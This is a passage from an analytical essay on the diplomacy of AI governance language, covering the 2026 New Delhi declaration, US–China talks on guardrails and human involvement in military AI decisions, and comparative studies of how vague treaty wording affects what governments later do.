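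On 20 February Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The same day, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that the EU would endorse the declaration, and gave strengthening global AI governance as one of its aims. With the disputed subjects removed, the declaration does not mention governance, so the United States and the EU could both endorse it without contradicting themselves. This is silence, the technique Byers found in the convention on hostage-taking, rather than ambiguity in the strict sense.

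Britain's endorsement is harder to explain by its stated reasons. It refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying the text lacked clarity on global governance, but then accepted the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention global governance and has only a few lines on security. Perhaps British officials thought it more acceptable to leave governance out than to deal with it badly. They may also have found it easier to sign once the Americans had decided to, although Downing Street had denied any such link in 2025.

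Much of the wider support probably came from the declaration's focus on affordable access to AI, which many developing countries want, rather than from the American position or the vagueness. India wrote the declaration, and its neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka endorsed it after not signing in Paris. The focus also suited the larger powers. Tsinghua AIIG, a research institute in Beijing, reported that a Chinese vice minister used the summit to promote a UN resolution on AI capacity-building and support for the Global South. Kratsios announced programmes to help developing countries finance imports of American AI.

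The two summits differed in host, subject and date, so two declarations cannot show how much each factor contributed. The refusals to sign are the best evidence, because refusing in front of the host strains diplomatic relations. In Paris, Britain refused because it found the text too unclear, while the United States apparently refused because it disliked what was clear. Acceptable content therefore explains the later American endorsement of the New Delhi declaration better than vagueness does, while what that declaration leaves out explains how the EU could endorse it too.

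### Generic promises and a common process

Critics thought that the signatories had given up too much to reach agreement. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued that the endorsement of the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda did not protect the public.

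Kak is right that the text is generic, since it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly breach it. Her inference from the American endorsement is weaker. The EU also endorsed the declaration, and its AI Act remained law, so agreeing to recognise voluntary measures did not oblige anyone to rely on them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more favourable. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most, provided that countries built binding ones on them. So far, governments have not turned the New Delhi text into binding law.

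Another defence of a generic declaration is that it keeps rivals in one process. This argument had some force in 2026 because, after Paris, some European officials had told CSIS they were thinking of asking for the summits to end for lack of tangible results. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the American endorsement suggested that the administration might accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposed new governance bodies. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, so the governments that endorsed the declaration will have at least one more occasion to negotiate together.

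But a common process has not stopped the United States and China from organising separate camps. Within six months of New Delhi, China had founded WAICO and American officials were drafting their letter telling countries to choose sides. The day before the declaration came out, the American government also put its more specific wishes into a bilateral statement with India, in which both countries promised a global approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India could accept this stronger language from one important partner, but the EU and China would almost certainly not have signed it.

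### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but issued no joint text on it. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the Beijing talks covered guardrails for AI, but nobody signed anything.

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before the Washington summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

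Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in September differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a new channel and a White House statement that the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) summarised the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and together prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported only a promise to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, and quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that there were "no specific new AI developments".

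The accounts diverged again after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Trump said both sides agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition, and that the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

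"Guardrails" and "human control" are separate phrases with different meanings. Guardrails are limits on what AI systems, or the people who build and use them, may do. In September, Trump had named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, which suggests that he was thinking of prosecuting offenders under existing law. Human control concerns whether people can direct and stop AI systems. A government could pursue either without the other. Productive ambiguity needs a text that both sides accept, as Israel and Egypt accepted Resolution 242, but each of these phrases has the formal backing of only one government.

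The most specific claim concerns military decisions and comes only from the US side. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

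Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent more fully. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", where SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Several of these words would need a definition before an officer could apply them:

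- "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, that a person watches and can intervene, or that a person chose the type of target hours earlier.
- "Major" has no threshold. Launching a ballistic missile is surely major, but a swarm of small drones attacking a few vehicles may not be.
- "SI" could cover all AI in military use or only systems more advanced than any that armies now have. On the second reading, the understanding would not yet restrict anything.

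Journalists made the commitment sound firmer than Bessent had. Faisal wrote in a headline that humans would stay "in control", and Udinmwen (2026) titled an article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Someone may be involved in a decision without controlling it or being in charge of it. Udinmwen also pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

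An earlier agreement between the two countries was firmer, though no more binding. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment covered only that decision, and each side could cite the other's version. Without a written Chinese version of the Shenzhen understanding, American officials can cite only Bessent's account of it.

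The lack of a text did help both leaders at home. Trump could keep rejecting AI regulation while his officials discussed risks with their Chinese counterparts, and Xi could present himself as the leader who had asked for safeguards. Neither had to defend wording the other had chosen. An unwritten agreement may have been the only kind the two could have reached on military AI in 2026, since the summit declarations avoid the subject and WAICO's members have excluded it. UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty in more than a decade.

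Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents would be a better test of whether the talks have practical results than another statement about guardrails. Officials would have to agree in writing on what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and to whom. They could borrow the OECD's definition of an AI incident, though China had no vote on it.

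## What shared terms mean in different regions

The summit declarations show which words governments can share, but not what each government means by them, so researchers have compared the documents that governments and international bodies write for their own purposes. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) concludes that the EU, the United States and China all write about AI "safety" and "risk" but use the words to govern different things. A project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy was more hopeful, concluding that international bodies with very different institutions want their AI rules to perform similar functions.

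### The words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang used semantic network analysis, a way of inferring what a term means in a set of texts from the words near it. They analyzed texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but do not list the rest. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. Then they moved a window of 15 terms through each region's texts, one term at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in the same window.

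Two common words will share some windows by chance, so the researchers scored each pair of words by a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = log₂(shared windows ÷ shared windows expected by chance) ÷ log₂(all windows ÷ shared windows)

A score of 0 means that two words appear together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they never appear apart. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975, out of about 7,400 (the total implied by the published scores). By chance, both words would appear in 1,626 × 975 ÷ 7,400 = 214 windows. They actually share 715, which is 3.34 times as many. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1.74, and dividing it by 3.37, the maximum for words that share 715 windows, gives a score of 0.52.

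The researchers linked the pairs of terms with high enough scores, kept some frequent links for essential words such as "safety", and measured each term's position in the resulting network. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality is high when the terms it is linked to also score highly, so this measure identifies tight clusters of words. Guo and Zhang interpret these clusters as the means by which authorities carry out their policies.

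| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "high risk", to 18 of 49 other terms | "risk", to 19 | *anquan* (safety or security), to 14 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | education, employment, finance | synthetic content, labels, content |
| Closest words to "safety" | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
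| Windows containing the closest word | 975 | 15 | 135 |

In EU law, the label "high risk" triggers a company's legal duties. The tightest European cluster concerns certification, including notified bodies, the independent organisations that inspect some products before sale. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, much like a medical device. In the American texts, they see safety as an engineering quality that separate agencies oversee in schools, workplaces and banks. The tightest Chinese cluster concerns generated content and its labels, and *anquan* is closest to "stability". From this they conclude that the Chinese government treats AI as infrastructure that must stay in line with the political order.

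A European regulator asks whether a system meets standards for health and rights, while a Chinese regulator asks whether a service threatens social stability. No rule converts an answer to one question into an answer to the other, a situation that has been called structural incommensurability. On this view, even officials who want to cooperate will struggle, and technical adjustments will not be enough.

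The American result is the weakest part of the evidence. A word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, so "robustness" and "reliability" almost certainly occur only once each in the American texts. "Robustness" and "safety" share 141 windows in the European texts but only 14 in the American ones. "Harm" is a better guide to the American meaning, since it shares 147 windows with "safety", compared with about 91 expected by chance. The American texts are also a poor guide to current policy, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

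The Chinese result is better supported, but Guo and Zhang overstate it when they call *anquan* a "super-node". "Safety" has 14 links in all three networks, and it comes first in China only because the other Chinese terms have fewer. Part of the contrast also comes from the Chinese language, which has one word for both safety and security. German does too (*Sicherheit*), and the German version of the AI Act is as official as the English one. If the researchers had used the German version, "safety" would have included cybersecurity and national security, although the law would have been the same.

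Despite these objections, there is still a difference between European concern with health and Chinese concern with stability, but it looks more like a difference of emphasis than proof that the two governments regulate different things.

### Similar functions in 1,041 documents

The Bennett School team studied eight international bodies in two papers. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding) covers 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covers another 327 from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. The team chose these last four to represent countries that studies of Western-led bodies overlook, and included the G20 because non-Western countries held its presidency for most of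 the period.

ChatGPT did the first round of coding. In *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) explain that they customised the program and gave it detailed instructions and academic guides to the method. For each document, it gave passages short labels, copied out a quotation to support each label, grouped the labels and picked out those about AI. A trial on the 63 UN documents produced more than 700 labels. For the 327 later documents, the researchers checked the quotations and built the themes themselves.

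All four of the later bodies shared ten themes. These include education and skills, work, gender equality, and climate policy, but also "policy development" and "international cooperation", which almost any international body would mention. Agreement is likely on themes this broad.

Turobov and colleagues attribute the overlap to functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions and tools can achieve the same outcome. For example, all four bodies want to keep AI from discriminating. APEC favours supervised trials such as sandboxes in its publications, while ASEAN uses its guide to ask companies for safeguards when they deploy a system. The African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI might widen, and G20 ministers ask for training data from many languages and cultures. The team therefore argues that governments should compare what each other's rules accomplish, without demanding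 identical laws.

The documents show that these bodies have similar aims, not that they have achieved them. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, writes that all four approaches to transparency let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. In the passage behind this claim, the African Union only asks for AI "aligned with the culture and aspirations of the African people". In its passage, the G20 welcomes a set of non-binding principles. Someone refused a loan by an AI system could not use either passage to challenge the refusal.

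Language models may be unreliable at comparing policies. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five models rate from 0 to 5 how similar policy documents were on 15 kinds of safety activity. The ratings depended heavily on the model. Three human experts also rated two pairs of documents and mostly agreed with one another, but the models differed from them by one to two points on average. This matters less for the Bennett team's work because they made the final judgments by hand, though checking quotations would catch passages that a model invented or misread but not passages that it missed.

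Turobov and colleagues also contrast bodies that start from principles with bodies that start from problems. The G20 starts from principles, because a group that includes the United States, China and Russia cannot easily agree on detailed rules. Its leaders endorsed "human-centered" AI in 2019, and its ministers later applied the idea to employment, the digital economy and culture. The African Union, ASEAN and APEC start from problems. One problem for ASEAN is that rules written for companies with legal departments would miss the roughly 117 million people who work in very small businesses, many of them informal.

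Rules that start from local problems are easier to put into practice, but neighbouring regions may solve the same problem in incompatible ways. Principles can keep rivals in agreement without ever affecting what officials do. The two approaches differ partly in degree, since ASEAN's guide on AI sets out seven general principles of its own.

### Whether the findings conflict

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Guo and Zhang counted which words occur together in three powers' policies, while the Bennett team looked at what international bodies want rules to do. For example, the American and Chinese governments could agree at the G20 that AI must not harm people and then protect their citizens from quite different harms.

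International documents also tend to look alike because the members of international bodies have already removed what they could not agree on, as the endorsers of the New Delhi declaration did with governance. Researchers at George Mason University used topic models, which sort texts by the words that tend to appear together, and found signs of a gap between international and national documents. Apart from the EU and the World Bank, international organisations did not cluster with countries. A similar analysis in The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* put EU countries in one cluster, while the United States and China did not cluster with any other state. So agreement among international bodies is weak evidence about what the United States and China want domestically.

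Whether AI rules look equivalent also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Almost all of them look equivalent if their function is described as "protecting people", but a researcher who compares laws 15 words at a time will find almost no two that do.

Researchers still disagree about what governments can do about their differences. Guo and Zhang think that coordination needs a shared object of regulation, which they say is missing. Turobov and colleagues think that governments can accept each other's methods now. A direct test would put one AI system, such as a program that screens job applicants, through the European and Chinese procedures and compare which faults each caught. Neither team did this. American and Chinese engineers work together at ISO, but that counts against only the strongest form of incommensurability.

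### Three readings of "sovereignty"

The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration promised to respect "national sovereignty". The organisers of a workshop in June 2026 called AI sovereignty "politically potent but analytically ambiguous", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Official texts from three regions show how far the readings differ:

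- **African Union:** Its 2022 Data Policy Framework defines data sovereignty as the view that data from a country's networks "should be protected and controlled by that state". Sovereignty here means control over a resource.
- **China:** In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called on those who supply AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". Sovereignty here means freedom from foreign interference.
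- **United States:** For Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi, sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". Sovereignty here means having the capability, which a country may buy from abroad.

Suppose an African hospital buys an American program to read X-rays, and the supplier stores the images overseas, as local law allows. On the American reading, the purchase strengthens the country's sovereignty if the hospital owns an excellent system. On the Chinese reading, the supplier has respected that sovereignty by obeying local law. On the African Union's reading, the country has lost some sovereignty because the state no longer controls the images. All three could endorse the New Delhi phrase and still disagree about how the purchase affects the country's sovereignty.

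When a shared term is ambiguous, coding texts into categories can hide the difference in meaning. Turobov and colleagues group ASEAN with the African Union as defenders of data sovereignty, against APEC and the G20, which promote the flow of data across borders. But the sentence they quote from the ASEAN ministers' statement is about AI that suits "local languages and cultures" and does not mention state control of data. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, so its government has endorsed texts on both sides. What a government signs depends on the forum as well as on its own view.

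### National narratives

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) trace these differences to national narratives, the stories a people tells about its history, its identity and the government's role in technology. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, published in the MIT Science Policy Review, they use case studies of pairs among the United States, China and the EU to argue that clashing narratives cause tension between two powers, which then hinders wider agreements.

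Yang and colleagues' diagnosis is close to Guo and Zhang's, but their remedy is closer to the Bennett team's. They write that policymakers would ideally learn to understand each other's narratives, but they recommend a more practical alternative, which is to look for narrow technical areas where governments need the same thing.

National narratives cannot fully explain a country's policy, because one country can have several. American policy shifted within weeks of the 2025 change of president, far faster than a story rooted in history is likely to change. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two American stories that clashed that summer. People who stress safety want global governance and slower development, while those who stress a race with China want American companies to stay ahead. But the second group's concern with national security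 also encourages the government to review and license those companies' models.

*Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, reports that local governments in the United States and China face similar problems and reach similar answers. National narratives may therefore limit what leaders can defend in public more than they limit what officials do about practical problems.

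### What texts cannot show about enforcement

A word's place in Guo and Zhang's networks is weak evidence of whether companies have to act on it. "High risk" has more links than any other term in their European network, yet EU legislators have postponed the duties that the label triggers. The Chinese word for "filing" occurs only about three times in the texts they analyse, but 346 generative AI services had completed that filing with China's internet regulator by the end of March 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record how governance should work and that daily practice may differ.

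Turobov and colleagues respond to the objection that regional frameworks have no enforcement. They argue that enforcement comes from training and pressure from other members, because a government without qualified staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, whatever the law requires. They are right that enforcement needs trained staff, but trained officials can still choose not to act, and the team gives no compliance figures to show that they do. The team also writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure of AI use, although ASEAN's guide is voluntary.

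The EU already judges whether other countries' protection of personal data is equivalent to its own. Its adequacy decisions let companies send personal data to a foreign country without extra safeguards. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent", not identical, and that the European Commission must examine practice as well as rules, though Turobov and colleagues describe the decisions as a demand for nearly identical law. They count 16 such decisions, covering 25 countries, after seven years of the EU's current data protection law. Governments can recognise different rules as equivalent, but the process is slow when someone has to check how those rules operate.

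## What governments do with vague terms after they sign

The fact that two governments use the same word in their texts does not show whether either acts on it, or what its officials think it requires. AI agreements are too recent to have much of a record. Governments have a longer record on human rights agencies, chemical weapons and drug patents, and researchers have used it to find out what happens to loosely worded commitments after adoption.

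### "Shall" and "may" in the Paris Principles

National human rights institutions are independent public agencies that protect human rights. Most can receive complaints from individuals, and many advise on new laws. The Paris Principles call on every country to establish one and describe how to design it. The UN General Assembly endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 1993, so governments are not legally required to follow them.

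*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) uses the Principles to test whether wording alone affects what governments do. This is usually hard to tell, because negotiators save loose wording for obligations they expect to be burdensome. If governments neglect a loosely worded obligation, the reason may be the wording or the burden.

The unusual drafting of the Principles removes most of this problem. In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days. They came from national agencies, campaign groups and UN bodies, and only a few represented governments. The organisers wanted existing agencies to cooperate more and did not plan to set a standard. While the others described how their agencies worked, four participants from the agencies of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines wrote a draft. They presented it on the last day, and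 the meeting adopted it unanimously without debate. The General Assembly endorsed the text two years later, unchanged and without a vote, and some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing. Governments therefore had almost no opportunity to weaken the provisions they disliked.

Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that make such an agency stronger. They classed eight as firmly worded because the Principles state them precisely and without options or conditions, usually with the verb "shall". They classed nine as flexible because the wording is vague, optional or conditional, usually with "may". The Principles omit the other five, such as a rule against dismissing the agency's leaders without cause. Another international lawyer repeated the classification and agreed on 21 of the 22. Law students then recorded which safeguards each of 107 countries had included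 when it founded its agency.

The firmly worded safeguards do not seem to have been easier to introduce than the flexible ones. Institutions founded before the Paris meeting had, on average, 63 per cent of the firm safeguards and 64 per cent of the flexible ones. Surveyed experts rated the two groups almost equally hard to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. They rated the firm ones somewhat more important, at 4.5 against 4.0, but they answered long after the Principles were adopted, which may have influenced their ratings.

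Among institutions founded after the meeting, the probability of having a given safeguard was 74 per cent if the Principles worded it firmly and 55 per cent if they omitted it. Flexible wording had no measurable advantage over omission. These figures compare different safeguards in the same group of institutions, so they do not describe a rise over time. To measure change over time, Linos and Pegram compared institutions founded before and after the meeting.

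| Probability of having the safeguard | Founded before Paris | Founded after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, all countries | 65% | 78% |
| Flexible wording, all countries | 65% | 58% |
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

This is probably because governments substitute one safeguard for another. An authoritarian government that wants to look respectable without having a strong watchdog can adopt every safeguard that outsiders can easily check and do less about the rest. An international network of these agencies gave an "A" to institutions with all the firmly recommended features, and the grade brought speaking rights in some UN bodies. Firm wording and a simple form of monitoring therefore reinforced each other, much as precision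 and enforcement do in the treaty model described earlier.

The fall among authoritarian states is less certain than the gap between firm and flexible wording. It is based on 30 states and compares institutions founded before 1991 with those that different countries founded later. The safeguards that the Principles omit also became rarer in authoritarian states, but that change was not statistically significant.

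The drafters knew the French and Australian agencies, which were commissions with several members, much better than they knew Latin America's ombudsmen, who are single officials investigating citizens' complaints. Features typical of ombudsmen were therefore more likely to become optional or be left out of the text. If the commission model had been spreading for some other reason, the firmly worded safeguards would have spread with it. Countries that already had a rival model nearby are therefore useful cases.

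Chile is one of them. Most of its neighbours had ombudsmen, but when Chile created its institution in 2009, legislators followed the Principles. They gave civil society groups a role and told the institution to work with international bodies, both of which were rare in the region before 1991. They did not let it receive individual complaints. The Principles say only that an institution "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints", and a minister, Antonio Viera-Gallo, argued that the power was therefore not indispensable. The regional representative of the UN's human rights commissioner objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it. Human rights advocates were thus arguing against applying an international human rights standard strictly, because regional practice was more generous.

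Conservative politicians had delayed the institute for years, fearing that it would revisit the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship, so they might have resisted a complaints power even if the Principles had required one. The government could cite the word "may" to justify leaving it out. Before the Paris meeting, 94 per cent of institutions had this power. A follow-up study, *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), found complaint-handling particularly useful because it helps an agency build broad public support.

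Linos and Pegram also found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up institutions sooner if the strong recommendations had been looser. In most of the other countries without an institution, civil war or dictatorship would probably have prevented one whatever the wording.

The results may reflect differences in obligation more than differences in precision. Linos and Pegram counted vague terms, options and conditions all as flexible wording, but most of the flexible provisions in the Principles are options. One of the firm provisions is itself vague, requiring that an institution "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible. The study is therefore strong evidence about the difference between "shall" and "may", but weaker evidence about a vague word such as "trustworthy".

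### Lawyers and a technology nobody foresaw

In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) separates two kinds of imprecision that most political scientists treat as one. He argues that vague terms, which have blurred boundaries, lead interpreters to disagree, while general terms, which are broad, lead them to agree even when a new technology gives some of them a strong reason not to.

Canfil starts from a principle of international law, named after the *Lotus* case of 1927, that whatever no rule prohibits is permitted. Each new technology is therefore either prohibited or permitted. If a treaty lists the banned items exactly, a new item is not on the list and its inventor can use it. If the ban is vague, a new item can plausibly be read as banned or permitted, so each government can choose the reading it prefers. A general ban makes the restrictive reading more plausible, because people ask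 whether the new item is a kind of the thing the treaty names. Canfil illustrates this with "no vehicles in the park", a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A park that banned horse-drawn carriages in 1885 would have had no rule against the motor car, which appeared a year later, whereas a ban on vehicles would have covered it.

Hart used the example partly to make a different point, that people who agree about cars may still argue about bicycles and roller skates. "Vehicle" is a general term, but it is also vague in borderline cases. A general term helps most when the new thing clearly fits it, as the car did.

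Canfil tested the theory on 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers, whom he recruited through five American law schools with an essay competition worth about 25,000 dollars in prizes. About a third were not American, and 41 per cent had experience of legal practice. The scenario was set in 2039, when a universal treaty limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. A country has invented a new satellite and would exceed its limit if the satellite counted as restricted. Participants had to write a legal opinion on whether it did. He varied three features of the scenario independently, which made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and gave each participant one at random:

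- **The technology:** The ordinary satellite differed only slightly from earlier ones. The novel one followed a path that never exactly repeats and that depends on the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun together.
- **The treaty:** The precise text referred, for example, to a "planetary barycenter", the point around which bodies in a planetary system orbit. The imprecise text replaced this with the more general "gravitational centerpoint".
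- **The client:** Some participants advised a neutral registration office. Others advised the government that had invented the satellite and considered it a top national priority.

Participants said whether the satellite was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale on which a higher score means a more restrictive opinion. For the ordinary satellite, precise wording raised the score by 1.659 points compared with imprecise wording. For the novel satellite, the effect of precise wording changed by −4.837 points, if that figure is the interaction term in his equation. The net effect of precision was then

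1.659 − 4.837 = −3.178

Precise wording thus produced opinions about three points more permissive when the technology was new, a difference of half the length of the scale. Under the imprecise text, participants tended to call both satellites restricted.

Advising the inventing government rather than the neutral office lowered the score by only 0.272 points, which was not statistically significant. This comparison tested whether the wording let each side find what it wanted. Participants did give different reasons, with advisers to the neutral office emphasising the treaty's plain meaning and the government's advisers warning that adopting a reading others would reject could damage its credibility and legitimacy.

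The experiment supports the argument about precision better than the argument about vagueness. In the imprecise treaty, two of the four variable clauses were general and two were vague. Canfil mixed them to make the test harder for his theory, so no participant saw a treaty that was vague but not general. His claim that vagueness divides interpreters depends on linguistics and earlier research.

The competition may also have made contestants less inclined to favor their client. They knew that a senior law professor would be a judge, so they had reason to write what a good lawyer would respect. A government adviser whose minister has already ordered the satellites faces pressure to justify that decision. Because a legal opinion is only advice, Canfil also examined what governments did in two disputes over chemical weapons.

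### Tear gas and novichok

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In March 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new, much stronger tear gases. American officials expected little trouble, because police forces around the world used tear gas, but even close allies complained.

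The United States had never ratified the Protocol, but President Nixon wanted to because it would strengthen his position in talks on a new treaty. In 1969 an official review concluded that international opinion probably favoured the restrictive reading. Of America's allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the permissive one. In 1975 President Ford ordered limits on the use of tear gas in war, and the United States joined the Protocol. In Canfil's account, the broad wording made the American reading too hard to defend.

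Ford conceded less than this suggests. He presented the limits as national policy and kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, and his officials still maintained that the Protocol itself did not cover tear gas. The Protocol's general wording seems to have changed American conduct, but it did not change the government's legal position.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is about 400 times longer and lists dangerous chemicals by their structure. The lists omitted novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had secretly developed. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used one of these agents against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman who later came into contact with the poison died. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

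The Convention's members took more than two years to add novichok agents to its lists. According to Canfil, a draft by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands would have covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, while a Russian counterproposal would have limited the same families to seven. Two months after the compromise took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not listed.

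Canfil goes too far in concluding that the members could not find Russia in breach because the Convention's text did not include novichok. The Convention's general definition of chemical weapons covers any toxic chemical intended for a purpose the treaty does not permit, whether or not it is listed, so an attack with novichok was illegal from the start. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors check.

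The correction strengthens part of his theory. One treaty contained both a general ban, which covered the new weapon immediately, and a precise list, which was not updated to include it for two years. But the correction also weakens his contrast between the two treaties. Russia escaped formal blame even though a general ban applied, because the wording could not settle who had carried out the attack.

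### Patent exceptions and the advantage of acting first

Legislators can settle what a vague treaty term means in their country by writing a more exact rule into national law. The TRIPS Agreement on patents lets governments take "appropriate measures" against the "abuse" of patent rights without defining either term. *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity* (Park and Konken, 2022) describes how Argentina and Brazil defined abuse differently in 1996. Argentina's law counted anti-competitive practices as abuse, and Brazil's also counted failure to use the patent. A foreign company that held a Brazilian patent but only imported the product might therefore have to accept a compulsory licence.

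The United States complained to the WTO about both laws in 2000. The governments settled each case before the WTO decided it. Brazil kept its law and promised to talk to American officials before using the disputed rule against an American patent holder.

Park and Konken then examined when WTO members wrote specific grounds for compulsory licences into their laws between 2000 and 2012, at the height of the HIV epidemic. The three grounds they studied were the public interest, patents the owner was not using, and patents that nobody could use without infringing another patent. Their model estimates how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in a given year, controlling for wealth, population, health spending and the number of people living with HIV.

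In one version of the model, the speed of democracies in adopting the public-interest ground, relative to other countries, was

e^(1.227 − 0.020 × A)

where e is about 2.718 and A is the percentage of people with HIV who were receiving treatment. If nobody was receiving it, democracies were about 3.4 times as likely as other countries to legislate in a given year. If half were, they were about 1.25 times as likely, and above roughly 61 per cent they were less likely. Park and Konken conclude that elected governments acted because voters needed the drugs.

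The same estimates can be read another way. In this version, scarce treatment barely affected how quickly democracies legislated, because the two coefficients almost cancel out (0.019 − 0.020 = −0.001). The gap between democracies and other governments arose mostly because the others legislated later when few patients had treatment. One possible reason is that countries with poor health services also had few patent lawyers. In other versions, which measure treatment as a share of the whole population, democracies did act sooner when the share was low, but the share is also low wherever HIV is rare.

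Countries with few patents of their own had a different reason to legislate. Each additional active patent on an HIV drug that a country's companies held was associated with a yearly likelihood of adopting the ground about unused patents that was about 15 per cent lower. Governments that depended on foreign companies thus tended to adopt the rule they could use against those companies. The evidence on the last ground is too thin to use, because the main version of the model has only 93 observations and its coefficient for democracy is implausibly large.

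Park and Konken measured when governments legislated, not whether early laws changed how anyone else read the treaty, but there are good reasons to expect that they would. Once a law is in force, an objecting government has to bring a case, pay for it and risk a ruling that extends the other side's reading to every member. Both sides may prefer to settle, and a settlement can leave the law standing. Legislators elsewhere can then copy a rule that has survived a challenge. Lawyers interpreting a treaty may also consider how its parties have applied it, although such practice carries most weight when it shows that the parties agree.

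The history fits this account fairly well. The year after the United States brought its complaints, WTO ministers confirmed in the Doha Declaration that each member could choose its own grounds for compulsory licences. The cost of HIV drugs and the African governments' campaign probably influenced that decision more than the two Latin American laws did. In 2012, India's patent office licensed a local company to make a cancer drug that Bayer had patented, partly because Bayer was not manufacturing it in India.

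But Brazil's reading never became settled law. TRIPS also forbids discrimination between imported and locally produced goods, and *Treaty Interpretation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Mercurio and Tyagi, 2010) still treated the legality of such rules as an open question ten years after the American complaint. By acting first, Brazil got a rule it could use and other governments could copy, but it could not make them accept its interpretation.

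### Advice, legislation and institutions

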